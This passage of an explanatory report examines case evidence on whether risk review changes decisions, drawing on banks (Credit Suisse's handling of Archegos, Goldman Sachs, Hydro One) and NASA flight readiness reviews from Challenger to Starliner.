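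*How experts gain influence*, by Mikes, Hall and Millo, compares the risk groups at two banks, "Saxon" and "Anglo". The groups had the same influence in theory, but the article reports that Saxon's did critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside its own specialism. It names four skills: trailblazing, toolmaking, teamwork and translation (making complex material clear to decision-makers). Saxon's group was strong in all four, while Anglo's was strong in only some.

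*Do they look to you?* (2013), a blog summary of research on influential experts, describes a risk group that gave divisional managers early versions of its scenario-planning templates. The managers discussed the templates with their senior staff, suggested changes, and could see how their comments affected the final version.

Managers who understand a template can use it to question a plan when nobody from the risk group is present, whereas a model that only the risk group can run has an effect only if somebody consults the group. But managers who help design a template can also remove the questions they would find awkward.

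Visibility is weaker evidence than a changed decision, but Saxon did link its scenarios to a process for acting on them. Kaplan and Mikes (2016) report in *Risk Management* that Saxon held quarterly face-to-face performance reviews and made individuals responsible for taking action.

### A review board that sets reserves

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which manages uncrewed missions for the American space agency NASA, lost two Mars spacecraft in 1999. One disappeared after a navigation error caused by mixing up imperial and metric units. The other probably crashed because software shut off its descent engine too early. JPL's risk staff had been concentrating on quality checklists. After the losses, the laboratory hired an experienced engineer, Gentry Lee, to create a new system. Lee believed he would not have received the authority or money without such failures.

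*Managing Risks* (Kaplan and Mikes, 2012) describes how the system works. At the start of a project, the team lists everything it can think of that might go wrong and makes a plan for each risk. A board of independent technical experts then challenges the design, the risk estimates and the plans. The board meets only once or twice a year, because the laws of physics do not change during a project, but its head meets the project leader every quarter.

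The board also decides how much money and time the team must hold in reserve for each component. A component that extends one from an earlier mission might need a financial reserve of 10% to 20%, while a completely new one that has never worked on Earth might need 50% to 75%.

In an invented example, a mission has a budget of $120 million. Its parts cost $100 million before reserves, of which $60 million is for designs adapted from earlier missions. The remaining component costs $40 million whether the engineers choose a proven design or a new one.

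| | With the proven component | With the new component |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted parts, with a 15% reserve | $69 million | $69 million |
| Remaining component | $46 million (15% reserve) | $64 million (60% reserve) |
| Total | $115 million | $133 million |

The board has not forbidden the new component, but using it puts the mission $13 million over budget. The team can look for more money, wait, or use the proven design. Engineers who know the usual reserves can do this calculation before the board meets, and some will probably choose the proven design at once.

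Kaplan and Mikes report that JPL has deferred or cancelled projects that could not fund the recommended reserves, though they do not say how many. This is strong evidence that the board's judgements affect decisions, because a project without enough reserves can be delayed or cancelled even if its engineers disagree with the board. Some of these projects might have been stopped anyway, since space projects also run short of money for other reasons.

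The arrangement depends on the board's expertise. A team could save a great deal by describing a new component as a small extension of an old one, and members without technical knowledge of the component might believe it. Kaplan and Mikes attribute the board's effectiveness to members who can challenge engineers on technical questions. JPL's risk function also influences whether projects begin and makes a final recommendation on launch, when spaceflight readiness reviews take place.

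### Workshops that steer investment

Hydro One, a Canadian electricity company, links discussion to money without giving its CRO formal power over decisions. Many of its risks build up slowly across the company, and no single group of staff knows enough to manage them all. Kaplan and Mikes describe a process with the following steps:

1. The CRO, John Fraser, runs dozens of workshops a year, in which employees from all levels and functions identify the main risks to the company's objectives.
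2. Employees vote anonymously on each risk, scoring its impact, its likelihood and the strength of existing controls from 1 to 5.
3. The group discusses the scores and agrees on a common view, which it records on a risk map. It recommends actions and names an owner for each major risk.
4. Technical experts, brought in by the risk group, challenge the engineers' investment plans and risk estimates.
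5. At an annual meeting, line managers defend their proposals in front of other managers and top executives. The company then allocates hundreds of millions of dollars, mainly to projects that reduce risk effectively for their cost.

The anonymous vote can reveal disagreement that an ordinary discussion would hide. Suppose four employees score a risk 5, 5, 1 and 1, and another four all score it 3. Both groups average 3, but someone in the first group may know something the others don't. A junior engineer can also give a high score without openly contradicting a superior. But the group learns the reason for the score only if the engineer then speaks up, so voting does not fully solve the problem of unshared facts.

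The workshop's judgements affect the budget through the company's measure of risk reduction per dollar. Suppose a new transformer costs $2 million and lowers a risk score by 6 points, while a control-room upgrade costs $5 million and lowers it by 10. The upgrade reduces risk more, but the transformer reduces it by 3 points per million dollars, compared with 2 for the upgrade. If the company cannot afford both, it should normally start with the transformer.

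Fraser's workshops help set the scale on which executives compare the two projects, so he does not have to win an argument about either. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he has some real authority but no formal authority. The chief executive also explicitly backs him, and without that backing the same workshops might have little effect on budgets.

Managers who want money have a reason to reveal risks they might otherwise hide, which Kaplan and Mikes count as a success. But these managers also have a reason to exaggerate the risks. The technical experts can check for this, and so can other managers, who have a reason to question the claims because they are competing for the same money.

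The process clearly connects risk discussions to investment decisions, but it is harder to tell how many decisions it changed, because an electricity company would replace dangerous equipment even without a workshop.

### Risk managers who sit with the business

A single trade can change a bank's risks, so annual meetings would be too slow. In 2007, JP Morgan Private Bank placed risk managers among the portfolio managers who invested clients' money. The risk managers reported both to business executives and to an independent risk function. When a portfolio manager proposed a trade, the risk managers assessed how it would affect the whole portfolio, including under extreme market stress.

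One of these risk managers, Gregoriy Zhikarev, told Kaplan and Mikes about portfolio managers who brought him three trades that all added to the same type of risk. He said that "nine times out of 10" they had not intended this, and that he then helped them redesign the trades. Each redesign would be a changed decision that never appeared in a committee's minutes.

The risk manager's estimate is much higher than the rate at which cancer teams change treatment plans, but it is not a measured rate. It covers only proposals where the model revealed a problem, and he was estimating his own influence. Colleagues may have found his objections easy to accept because he was showing them something they had missed about their own trades, early enough for them to change course.

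Risk managers who work this closely with the business may start helping colleagues complete deals and stop questioning the deals, which Kaplan and Mikes call "going native". The Basel Committee insists on independent risk staff to prevent this. But Saxon's CRO told researchers that the risk function had been "so independent as to be totally irrelevant" when the CRO arrived, because it criticised decisions only after the business had made them.

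At both Saxon and JP Morgan Private Bank, one group of risk staff advised managers from inside the business, and a separate group oversaw compliance. This lets a bank have both early advice and independent checks, provided the independent group also learns about problems early enough to act.

### What happens before directors meet

Board members are much further from individual trades, so they depend on what others choose to show them. Zhivitskaya (2015) studied this dependence in her doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *The practice of Risk Oversight since the Global Financial Crisis*. She conducted 61 interviews, 15 of them with non-executive directors, who sit on the board but do not run the business. She also made two stays, of eight and nine weeks, inside financial institutions in London.

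Directors on risk committees were still "feeling their way" towards a stable idea of their role. They had to balance obligations to shareholders and regulators with their relationship with management, and it was not always clear where oversight ended and management began. Committee chairs gave Stulz and colleagues a more settled picture, describing themselves as active monitors. The boundaries between the three lines were also blurred in practice.

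Zhivitskaya uses the term "information intermediaries" for staff who turn a firm's data into information directors can use. They develop the information, communicate it and monitor what happens next, often going back and forth with the people involved. Getting accurate and complete information to directors was a continuous struggle.

Staff therefore partly settle some of a committee's choices before it meets. If they leave a risk out of the papers, or average it with several smaller ones, directors are unlikely to ask for action on it. Directors can also influence managers, since a request for a new figure may lead a manager to discover a problem and fix it before the next meeting.

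*The role of roles in risk management change* followed a large Italian bank, "Banca Valle", over several years as it changed its approach to risk. Groups such as risk experts, management accountants, top managers and directors had their own interests and supported different systems, and power shifted depending on who controlled the relevant information. The study suggests that interactions between these groups could raise awareness of risk and help carry it into strategic planning.

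A similar contest took place at Goethebank, where the head of the economic capital team proposed using the team's figures to monitor business performance, partly because they had shown the trouble in insurance before the accounts did. The strategy and control department already had its own measures and resisted the proposal. The head of the team withdrew it and left the bank, and the figures did not become part of the bank's planning despite their earlier warning.

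### A few sites, chosen for access

These studies are much better evidence of how risk staff gain influence than of how often they have it. Kaplan and Mikes chose organisations whose risk systems had lasted at least five years and had the active support of top management, and both conditions favour success. If only five in 50 organisations had influential risk staff, these criteria could select mainly those five.

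Top management's support could also explain much of what the researchers saw, because executives who take risk seriously may fund good workshops and also make careful decisions for other reasons. Mikes partly avoids this problem by including banks where risk officers had little say in strategy, but with only seven banks she could not separate the effect of their methods from differences in business, history and leadership.

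There are also fewer independent cases than publications. Hydro One appears in both of Kaplan and Mikes' articles and is the power company in *The Triumph of the Humble Chief Risk Officer* (Mikes, 2014). John Fraser of Hydro One co-wrote an earlier account of the company, *The Rise and Evolution of the Chief Risk Officer* (Aabo, Fraser and Simkins, 2005). Together these accounts give more detail about one company, but their agreement does not show that the method works elsewhere.

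Kaplan and Mikes complain that surveys of risk management do not show how often risk professionals stop dangerous projects. Their own case studies give examples and plausible mechanisms, but they do not measure how often this happens either. Researchers with this kind of access could use the method of the cancer studies and record each proposed trade before an embedded risk manager saw it.

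## Inquiries into bank losses and misconduct

After a serious loss, supervisors, governments or the bank's own directors often order an inquiry. Investigators can read minutes and emails and question those who attended meetings, so they can sometimes establish what a committee knew, what it decided and what happened next. Most inquiries cover a single failure, but one early report on the financial crisis compared firms that did badly with those that did better.

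### Large firms at the start of the financial crisis

In the autumn of 2007, seven supervisory agencies from five countries sent a questionnaire to eleven large banks and securities firms and then met their senior managers. The market for American subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) was collapsing, and some of the firms had lost far more than others. The Senior Supervisors Group published the results in *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008).

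In general, the firms that had done better shared information more effectively between units. Some had identified their main risks by mid-2006, which gave them up to a year to sell or hedge their positions while doing so was still affordable. At other firms, senior managers did not discuss the risks until 2007, when it was becoming too late.

The largest losses came from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities backed by pools of other debt, mostly subprime mortgages. Some of the more successful firms learned from their consumer-lending businesses that more borrowers were defaulting, and used this to decide how much CDO business to do. At some of the other firms, managers in one business knew that lending standards were slipping while colleagues elsewhere kept buying assets of declining quality. These firms had much the same problem as the students in hidden profile experiments,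 but unlike the experimenters, they had not brought together the people who held the relevant facts.

The supervisors found no problem with the independence of risk staff at the firms they visited. But risk staff had less contact with business managers at the firms that did worse, and some of those firms had no effective forum where the two groups could meet often. The supervisors favoured risk committees that meet frequently and include business heads, risk officers, finance and legal staff as equal partners.

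This is the best comparison of its kind, but it is weak. The supervisors knew which firms had lost money before they asked the firms about their meetings, and managers of a successful firm are likely to credit their own good discussions. The supervisors did not publish how many firms on each side had an effective forum. The better firms also valued their securities more sceptically and charged business units for the cash they might need in a crisis, and either practice could explain smaller losses. Some firms recognised the risks and chose to accept them, so sharing information did not guarantee caution. The Senior Supervisors Group also finished its analysis before the turmoil ended, which it described in its covering letter as its most important caveat.

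### Goldman Sachs cuts its mortgage exposure

A December 2006 meeting at Goldman Sachs is an example of a cross-functional discussion that led to action. Executives there decided to reduce the firm's exposure to subprime mortgages, according to *Early 2007*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official American report on the crisis. The mortgage desk had lost money on ten consecutive trading days, according to HousingWire.

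David Viniar, the chief financial officer, who was also responsible for risk management, called the meeting. In *Testimony by David A. Viniar to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations*, he recalled that it brought together senior business leaders, mortgage traders, and staff from the independent risk and control groups. They reviewed the firm's positions in detail and could not agree on where the market was heading, but they decided to cut the exposure because prices had fallen and become more volatile.

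Soon afterwards, a managing director told the sales team to sell older mortgage positions even at a small loss, and Viniar wrote to a senior colleague that one position was "reasonably sensible but is just too big". Senate investigators later found that the mortgage department went from $6 billion net long in December, a position that would gain if prices rose, to $10 billion net short in February.

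Few cases show such a clear link between a discussion, an instruction and a change in holdings. But Goldman may not have needed the meeting, because it revalued its positions every day and the traders might have sold after ten days of losses without being asked. The meeting was also called specially by an executive with authority over the result, so it is weak evidence about standing committees. Viniar described the meeting while defending the firm before a Senate panel.

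Goldman also took on new risk after the decision. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reports that by February the firm's value at risk, an estimate of how much it could lose in unfavourable markets, had reached a record, mainly because it had bet on falling mortgage prices. A review that protects a firm can also leave other people with the risk. Goldman reduced its exposure partly by selling mortgage securities to clients, one of which sued it for fraud. Goldman denied the claims.

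### How Archegos outgrew its limits

At Credit Suisse, the Counterparty Oversight Committee discussed Archegos twice in the six months before the client's default cost the bank about $5.5 billion. The bank was exposed because it held so little collateral. In 2019 Archegos asked for lower margin on its swaps, saying that a competitor offered better terms, and Credit Suisse cut the rate from an average of about 20% to 7.5%. At the time, Archegos's swaps were mostly bets on falling prices and partly offset the shares it held at the bank. By the spring of 2020 its overall position was a bet on rising prices, so the reason for the lower rate no longer applied, but Credit Suisse kept it in place.

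The margin was also static, meaning the bank set it in dollars when a swap began and did not raise it as the position grew. Suppose Archegos takes a swap on $100 million of shares and deposits $7.5 million. If the shares double in price, the bank pays Archegos its $100 million gain and still holds only $7.5 million, or 3.75% of a position now worth $200 million. A 10% fall would then cost Archegos $20 million. If Archegos could not pay, the deposit would cover less than half of that loss.

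Credit Suisse had a contractual right to demand more margin at three days' notice. The investigators the bank hired from Paul, Weiss concluded that managers did not use this right because they feared losing the client.

By August 2020, the bank's potential exposure to Archegos was more than 25 times its limit, but risk staff discounted this figure because they distrusted the bank's new model. Stress exposure was more than three times its limit, so the business asked to measure Archegos against a milder scenario, and the risk function agreed. Archegos exceeded the limit under that scenario too.

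At about this time, the credit analyst who covered Archegos warned his supervisor that the business's risk team was no longer reliable. The team's head had come from sales, where he had looked after Archegos for several years. The analyst complained that the head was learning the job from people who lacked the backbone to refuse clients.

### The meeting of September 2020

When the committee took up Archegos on 29 September, the head of that team told the members that he and the credit team had already agreed on four steps:

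- Archegos would post higher margin on new trades.
- It had moved $500 million of hard-to-sell securities away from Credit Suisse.
- The bank would discuss extra margin for a one-sided portfolio with the client.
- The swaps would move to another British subsidiary, which accepted more risk.

The fourth step would reduce the breach without making the positions safer. Credit staff added that Archegos used five or six times leverage, compared with two or three times for similar funds. As far as the investigators could find, nobody called for urgent action, and the committee set no deadline for ending the breaches.

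The minutes also listed two follow-up tasks, one of which was to compare the margin the bank held with what its standard method would require. That comparison would have shown the members how large the shortfall was. Nobody completed either task, and the staff who dealt with Archegos did not remember being given them. Members later described the committee's discussions as "collegial", and one said the committee had no "teeth".

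The committee had left the existing plan unchanged, and its discussion may have helped the business. Three days later, the credit team asked the British subsidiary for a higher stress ceiling and mentioned that the committee had discussed the client that week. The officer who passed the request on for approval also mentioned the review. The notice from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the British bank supervisor, gives the same order of events. The head of the business's risk team later insisted that the committee had approved his gradual approach.

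### The meeting of March 2021

In February 2021, software engineers calculated that Archegos would owe $3 billion more if its swaps followed the margin rules that already applied to its ordinary share account. The investigators found no evidence that the head of the business's risk team shared this figure with the credit team. He had an analyst draft softer rules, which would have raised about $1.3 billion. He sent these to Archegos, which did not respond.

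The credit team separately wanted $1 billion in additional margin. The business objected that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business" and requested $750 million. Archegos agreed to $500 million, most of which was spare collateral it already kept at the bank.

The committee met again on 8 March. Its papers showed that Archegos's portfolio at the bank had reached $21 billion, and the credit team pointed out that the next largest client in the swaps business had $5 billion. The committee ordered a move to dynamic margining, which the business had proposed to the client two weeks earlier. It added only a timetable and the fallback request for $250 million. No one present could explain to the investigators how the committee had arrived at that amount, although some remembered the head of equities suggesting it.

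The table compares the fallback with other sums that were at stake.

| Margin | Amount | Share of the final loss |
|---|---|---|
| The committee's fallback | $250 million | 5% |
| The proposal already with Archegos | About $1.3 billion | 24% |
| Swaps under the rules for the share account | About $3 billion | 55% |
| Spare margin returned to Archegos, 11–19 March | $2.4 billion | 44% |

The percentages are only a guide to scale, because they assume that Archegos would have paid the extra margin and that each dollar of it would have reduced the loss by a dollar. The investigators declined to estimate how much a different course would have saved. In February, Archegos had claimed to have $6.6 billion in cash and spare margin. Even if the bank had fully carried out the committee's decision, the fallback would have made little difference.

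The bank did not carry it out. Archegos cancelled three calls about dynamic margining at the last minute and meanwhile asked for its spare margin back. Both the credit team and the business's risk team approved every payment. The bank owed Archegos this money but could have demanded more initial margin at the same time. The bank also let Archegos add $1.48 billion of new positions, although at a much higher average margin of 21%. On 24 March Archegos told the bank that it could not meet the next day's margin call.

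The chief executive of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer both recalled first hearing about Archegos that evening. Three of their direct reports had sat on the committee. Credit Suisse's chief executive, Thomas Gottstein, told reporters that "Archegos was discussed, but it was not escalated," according to Fortune (2021). Archegos's name had appeared 45 times in the papers of four other risk committees in 2020 and 2021, but in only eight sets of minutes.

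The risk staff won some concessions, including the $500 million and the higher margin on new trades, by negotiating directly with the business rather than through the committee. Both times the committee met, it largely adopted what the business had already planned. The investigators concluded that the committee's discussions falsely reassured members that somebody was managing the risk.

### Three other banks

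The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) ordered an inquiry into Commonwealth Bank of Australia after the country's financial intelligence agency accused the bank of breaking money-laundering law. In 2018 the inquiry panel concluded that years of financial success had made the bank complacent. It found that the board and its committees had not challenged management enough on non-financial risks, and that managers were slow to fix known problems. The panel also criticised the bank for putting collaboration ahead of timely results when making decisions. The same criticism would apply to Credit Suisse's collegial committee.

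At Wells Fargo, an American bank, retail staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without customers' permission. In a 2017 report, the bank's independent directors blamed the sales culture and a decentralised structure that left the central risk function with little authority over the retail business. The retail business had its own risk officer, who reported to the head of that business. The board learned only through the bank's settlements with the authorities in September 2016 that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees over sales practices.

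Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve's review, published the following month, found that the bank had repeatedly exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk since 2017. In 2022 the bank changed its assumptions about how long depositors would leave their money in their accounts, which reduced the measured risk but not the actual risk. Credit Suisse had done much the same by adopting a milder scenario for Archegos. Silicon Valley Bank also had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. The review criticised the Federal Reserve's own supervisors for not making the bank fix problems they had already identified.

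### Four types of failure

These cases suggest four ways in which risk review can fail to change a decision, each with a different remedy.

| Failure | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tells the forum | Wells Fargo's directors did not know how many staff the bank had dismissed | Direct reporting from risk staff to the board |
| The forum or risk function knows but lacks authority | Wells Fargo's central risk staff had little power over the retail business | An approval gate or a veto |
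| The forum does not use its authority | Credit Suisse's committee left the plan for Archegos unchanged in September 2020 | Escalation that does not depend on disagreement |
| Nobody carries out the decision | Credit Suisse never collected the $250 million | A deadline, with an automatic penalty for missing it |

The committee's members already knew in September 2020 that Archegos had broken its limits, so more information would probably not have helped. After the default, Credit Suisse began introducing a rule to escalate breaches of potential-exposure limits above $10 million if they lasted more than five days. These would go to the executive board and then to the board's risk committee, whether or not anyone disagreed about them.

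It can be hard to tell whether a committee lacked authority or failed to use it. The committee's mandate covered decisions on reducing the risk from individual clients, but the member who said it had no teeth evidently did not think it could impose those decisions. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it had formal authority but little real authority.

One case can also involve several failures. In March 2021, the committee apparently did not know that the existing proposal would raise about $1.3 billion. It chose a much smaller fallback, which nobody enforced.

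Credit Suisse had also left its authority unused in two earlier reviews of Archegos. Archegos's founder, Bill Hwang, had settled insider-trading allegations in 2012, and his previous fund had pleaded guilty to wire fraud. The bank reviewed the risk to its reputation in 2015 and 2018, with the business, compliance and other control functions taking part. Both times it kept the client and imposed no conditions. For the 2018 review, the business resubmitted some of the documents it had used in 2015.

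### Hindsight and missing comparisons

Investigators know the outcome, which can make a reasonable decision look careless. At the end of 2020, the gradual approach to Archegos appeared to be working. Stress exposure had fallen from $921 million in August to $345 million in December, and the client had never missed a margin call. Someone reviewing the September decision in late December might have called it a success, but stress exposure jumped to $1.46 billion in January.

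However, the case against the committee rests only partly on hindsight. The analyst wrote his warning before the September meeting, and the limits had been set in advance to show when exposure was too high. Some of the improvement was also misleading, because Archegos had added bets against broad share indices. These lowered its measured exposure but gave little protection against a fall in the few companies where it had invested most.

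Inquiries also choose cases because they ended in failure. The committee considered four or five clients a month, which would be about 30 cases between September and March, and the investigators reconstructed only one of them in detail. The committee may have tightened terms for some of the other clients. Members' descriptions of its meetings suggest that it did not usually do this, but they gave those descriptions after the disaster.

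The people who order an inquiry can influence what it covers. Credit Suisse's investigators worked for a committee of the bank's own directors. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* points out that the investigators' report never mentions the capital allocation and risk management committee, which was supposed to pass important risks up to the executive board. The investigators found no particular fault with the design of the bank's committees, but readers cannot check that finding for a committee the report leaves out.

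The most useful missing evidence is about the other banks that dealt with Archegos. Their losses varied, and Nomura, a Japanese bank, lost nearly $3 billion, according to The Trade's *Scathing report highlights internal failures relating to Archegos at Credit Suisse*. The banks faced the same client and many of the same shares in the same week, so comparing their committees would avoid many of the problems with statistical studies of bank risk.

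Differences in margin would still complicate the comparison. Archegos had told Credit Suisse that its other banks required more margin and adjusted it as its positions changed. A bank with those terms might have escaped a large loss even if its committee was as passive as Credit Suisse's. Researchers would need to know who had insisted on the stricter terms, and whether the business would have relaxed them if nobody had refused.

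## Readiness reviews in spaceflight

A spacecraft cannot launch until somebody approves it, and the planned date, the decision and the outcome are usually public. This makes it easier to see whether a review changed anything than it was at Credit Suisse, where the committee could discuss Archegos and leave every position open. Four cases at NASA are unusually well documented. In two, the reviews changed nothing and the crew died. In the other two, NASA held back a launch or a crew.

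### Who certifies what

NASA typically holds a flight readiness review about two weeks before a launch. *Getting to "Yes"* (Kohut and Cohen, 2013), an article in NASA's own magazine, describes how teams gather in one room, report on the parts of the mission they are responsible for, and declare themselves "go" or "no-go" at the end. Engineers have normally settled the technical questions before the review, so most reviews end in a unanimous "go". Much of a review's effect may therefore come earlier, when engineers fix what they expect the board to question.

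For the space shuttle, contractors and NASA managers signed certificates for their own hardware. The certificates went from each project to the shuttle programme and then to headquarters, where a senior official gave final consent. A mission management team dealt with problems that arose between the review and the landing.

Under current NASA policy, people who disagree with a decision can support it anyway or file a formal dissent, which managers must document and pass upwards, if necessary to the head of the agency. In a notice about the Starliner capsule, NASA (2024) said that officials present and reconcile formal dissents at the agency-level readiness review. The people polled at the review include technical authorities, engineering, safety and medical officials with a reporting line outside the programme.

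### Challenger and the evening before launch

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, recommended against launching Challenger the next morning. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the booster joints, and the engineers feared that cold would make them too stiff to work. The worst leak of gas past a seal had happened on the coldest previous launch, when the seals were at 53°F (12°C). The engineers expected the seals to be at about 29°F (−2°C) for this launch.

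The formal readiness review had already approved the flight, so the engineers made their case by telephone to managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster project. The managers pointed out that gas had also leaked on one of the warmest flights. One asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. But another said he would not launch against the contractor's recommendation, so Thiokol could still stop the launch.

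Thiokol's managers then asked to talk privately. During a break of about half an hour, a senior executive told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided, without polling the engineers, in favour of launching, and Thiokol faxed its approval to NASA. The vice president later told the presidential commission on the accident that they had been trying to prove the boosters would not work, but could not.

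The evidence linking seal damage to cold was stronger than it looked that evening. The debate concentrated on flights with damaged seals, which had taken place in both cold and warm weather, and nobody presented a comparison that included the flights without damage. The commission later made that comparison. Seals were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300.

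The manager of the shuttle programme and the headquarters official who gave the final consent never heard about the engineers' objection. They did not know that Marshall had placed a formal constraint on launches because of the seals and then waived it for six flights in a row. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. It concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position to accommodate a major customer.

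### Normalised deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed much of this account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that Marshall's managers had largely followed the rules, including the rules on what to report upwards. Hot gas first eroded a seal on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, although the design allowed for no erosion. Engineers analysed the damage, found a margin of safety and recommended flying again. Over the following years they did the same after worse damage on later flights, and readiness reviews accepted their reasoning.

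Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. A group sees equipment depart from its expected performance, explains why the departure is tolerable, and treats the new performance as the standard for judging the next departure. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule or knowingly risking lives. By January 1986, Thiokol's engineers were arguing against a position they had helped to establish, and their data fell short of what NASA normally required from anyone proposing a change.

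The commission's account implies that NASA mainly needed to get objections to the top. On Vaughan's account, senior officials might have launched even if they had heard the objection, because they shared the assumptions of the people below them. Nobody can test whether they would have. But NASA reformed its reporting after the Challenger accident, and 17 years later it lost another shuttle, Columbia, to a defect it had learned to accept.

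### Columbia and the photographs nobody took

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds into the flight, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Foam had broken off during many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a piece had struck a booster. The next readiness review accepted the risk and asked for an investigation into the cause, but managers later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's launch.

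The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, found that staff had made three separate attempts to get photographs of the wing, which would have required help from the military. The chair of the mission management team asked who needed the pictures and whether there was a formal requirement for them. When she could not find one, she ended the effort. The engineers assessing the damage had no good way to show that they needed photographs, because the best evidence would have come from the photographs themselves.

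The engineers resorted to a computer model developed from tests with far smaller pieces of debris. A manager then told the mission management team that the engineers had concluded the crew was safe, but did not explain how uncertain that conclusion was. The team met five times during the 16-day mission, although the rules required daily meetings. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and Columbia broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

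A different decision might have saved Columbia's crew. In a study requested by the accident investigation board, NASA judged that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible if managers had recognised the damage early enough.

The board adopted much of Vaughan's analysis, but she had worked with its investigators, so this was not independent confirmation. It recommended that NASA create a technical authority to control technical standards and waivers, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA did so over the following years. In 2003 it also set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, whose specialists can examine a problem independently of the programme concerned.

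### Three reviews for a broken valve

NASA had a chance to use these changes in 2009, before the shuttle Discovery flew mission STS-119. On the previous shuttle mission, a fragment had broken off a valve that controlled the flow of hydrogen gas to the fuel tank. Engineers did not know whether another fragment could puncture a gas line and destroy the vehicle. Only 12 valves were certified for flight, and nobody had made new ones for years.

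Discovery was originally due to launch on 12 February, according to Spaceflight Now. Minutes quoted in Bergin's *Understanding the threats* (2009) show that the first readiness review, on 3 February, postponed the launch by a week so that engineers could build a case for flying. Laboratories fired fragments at sections of pipe while other engineers calculated the speed and path a loose piece would have.

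The shuttle programme came to the second review, on 20 February, with a written recommendation to accept the risk and fly with the valves already installed, according to NASASpaceflight's *STS-119* (2009). But *NASA officials poised for shuttle launch date debate* (Harwood, 2009) had reported a day earlier that some managers wanted to redesign the valves before another flight.

More than 100 people attended the meeting, which lasted over 13 hours. Results were still arriving, and one chart of safety margins had entries marked "to be determined". An engineering manager then learned by telephone, and had to tell the whole room, that one laboratory had tested fragments made of the wrong material. The fragments were softer than the real ones, so the encouraging results did not show that a gas line would survive.

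The chairman, Bill Gerstenmaier, described how a delay would affect the shuttle schedule and the space station. Kohut and Cohen report that a few people heard this as pressure to approve the flight, while others thought he was providing necessary context. Gerstenmaier then gave each group 40 minutes to confer privately before polling them. The engineering and safety organisations and some centre directors said they had not seen an adequate case for flying, and NASA did not set a launch date.

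At Thiokol, managers overruled their engineers in a private discussion before anyone outside heard the result. At the 2009 review, the engineering and safety groups each reported their own position to the chairman. One engineer said afterwards that people had listened when her side was not ready, and that they had not always done so.

The delay also gave engineers time to solve the inspection problem. They could see small cracks under a microscope only after polishing a valve, which made it unfit to fly. A method that detects flaws with electric currents had seemed useless because the probe was too large. An engineer at Marshall tried it anyway and got promising results. A team then refined it with better equipment. By early March, Discovery had three replacement valves that had passed this inspection, according to Bergin's *PRCB boosts FRR opportunity to approve March launch for STS-119*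 (2009). The third review approved the flight on 6 March, and Discovery launched nine days later.

This is one of the clearest examples of a changed decision in the evidence on risk review. The programme had written down its plan before the meeting, as some doctors record a treatment plan before a cancer conference. NASA then flew later and with different valves, though nobody knows whether the old ones would have failed.

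### Starliner comes home empty

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on a test flight planned to last 8 to 14 days. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and it could dock only after four recovered. Ground tests later showed that heat could make a Teflon part swell and block the propellant. Engineers could not say how much use the thrusters would withstand on the return flight.

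Boeing said publicly on 2 August that it was confident in the capsule. At a readiness review on 24 August, NASA decided to return it without the astronauts, who came home months later on a SpaceX Dragon. All the NASA organisations polled agreed, including three technical authorities, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA* (2024). The people with doubts did not have to prove that the thrusters would fail. In its announcement, NASA (2024) explained that the uncertainty and the lack of agreement among experts did not meet its requirements for human spaceflight.

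The decision may have been largely settled before the review met. An uncrewed return had looked increasingly likely for weeks, and the official who chaired the review said that until a week earlier he had hoped to have the answers in time. But because any crewed return would need the review's approval, unresolved doubts mattered long before the meeting.

NASA's later investigation, based partly on 66 interviews, found that the argument had been much more hostile than the unanimous poll suggested. *We failed them* (2026), in The Space Review, reports that some interviewees felt NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. They described optimistic presentations that felt like lobbying, and one compared holding an opposing view to "pushing a rock uphill". People also recalled yelling. Roulette reported for Reuters that one official told the investigators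 there was no clear way to resolve conflicts between the teams.

This differs sharply from what managers said at the time. In The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024), the manager of NASA's commercial crew programme described a "tense technical discussion" but denied any yelling and screaming. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that advises NASA and Congress, credited the programme in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) with revealing NASA's "strong cultural foundation" for dealing with safety questions. The accounts may partly concern different meetings, but the panel's praise still shows how easily outsiders can miss a bitter dispute when the final decision is cautious.

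The investigators also criticised the decision to launch. Thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed flights, and tests before the first flight had shown that the thrusters might overheat beyond their qualified limits. NASA accepted the risk without resolving the cause. This closely resembles the history of the O-rings and the foam, although the investigators emphasised NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry crews.

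Starliner landed safely in September 2024, so the astronauts would probably have survived the trip. But one of the crew module's thrusters failed on the way down, and the investigators found that losing the remaining backup would have killed anyone on board. The safe landing does not make the decision a mistake. With seats available on a Dragon, NASA had little to gain from returning the crew on Starliner, so even a small probability of disaster was enough to rule it out.

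### The burden of proof and other differences

| | Challenger | Columbia | STS-119 | Starliner's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | On engineers, to show the seals would fail | On engineers, to show they needed photographs | On the programme, to show the valves were safe | Officially on those favouring a crewed return; some staff felt the reverse |
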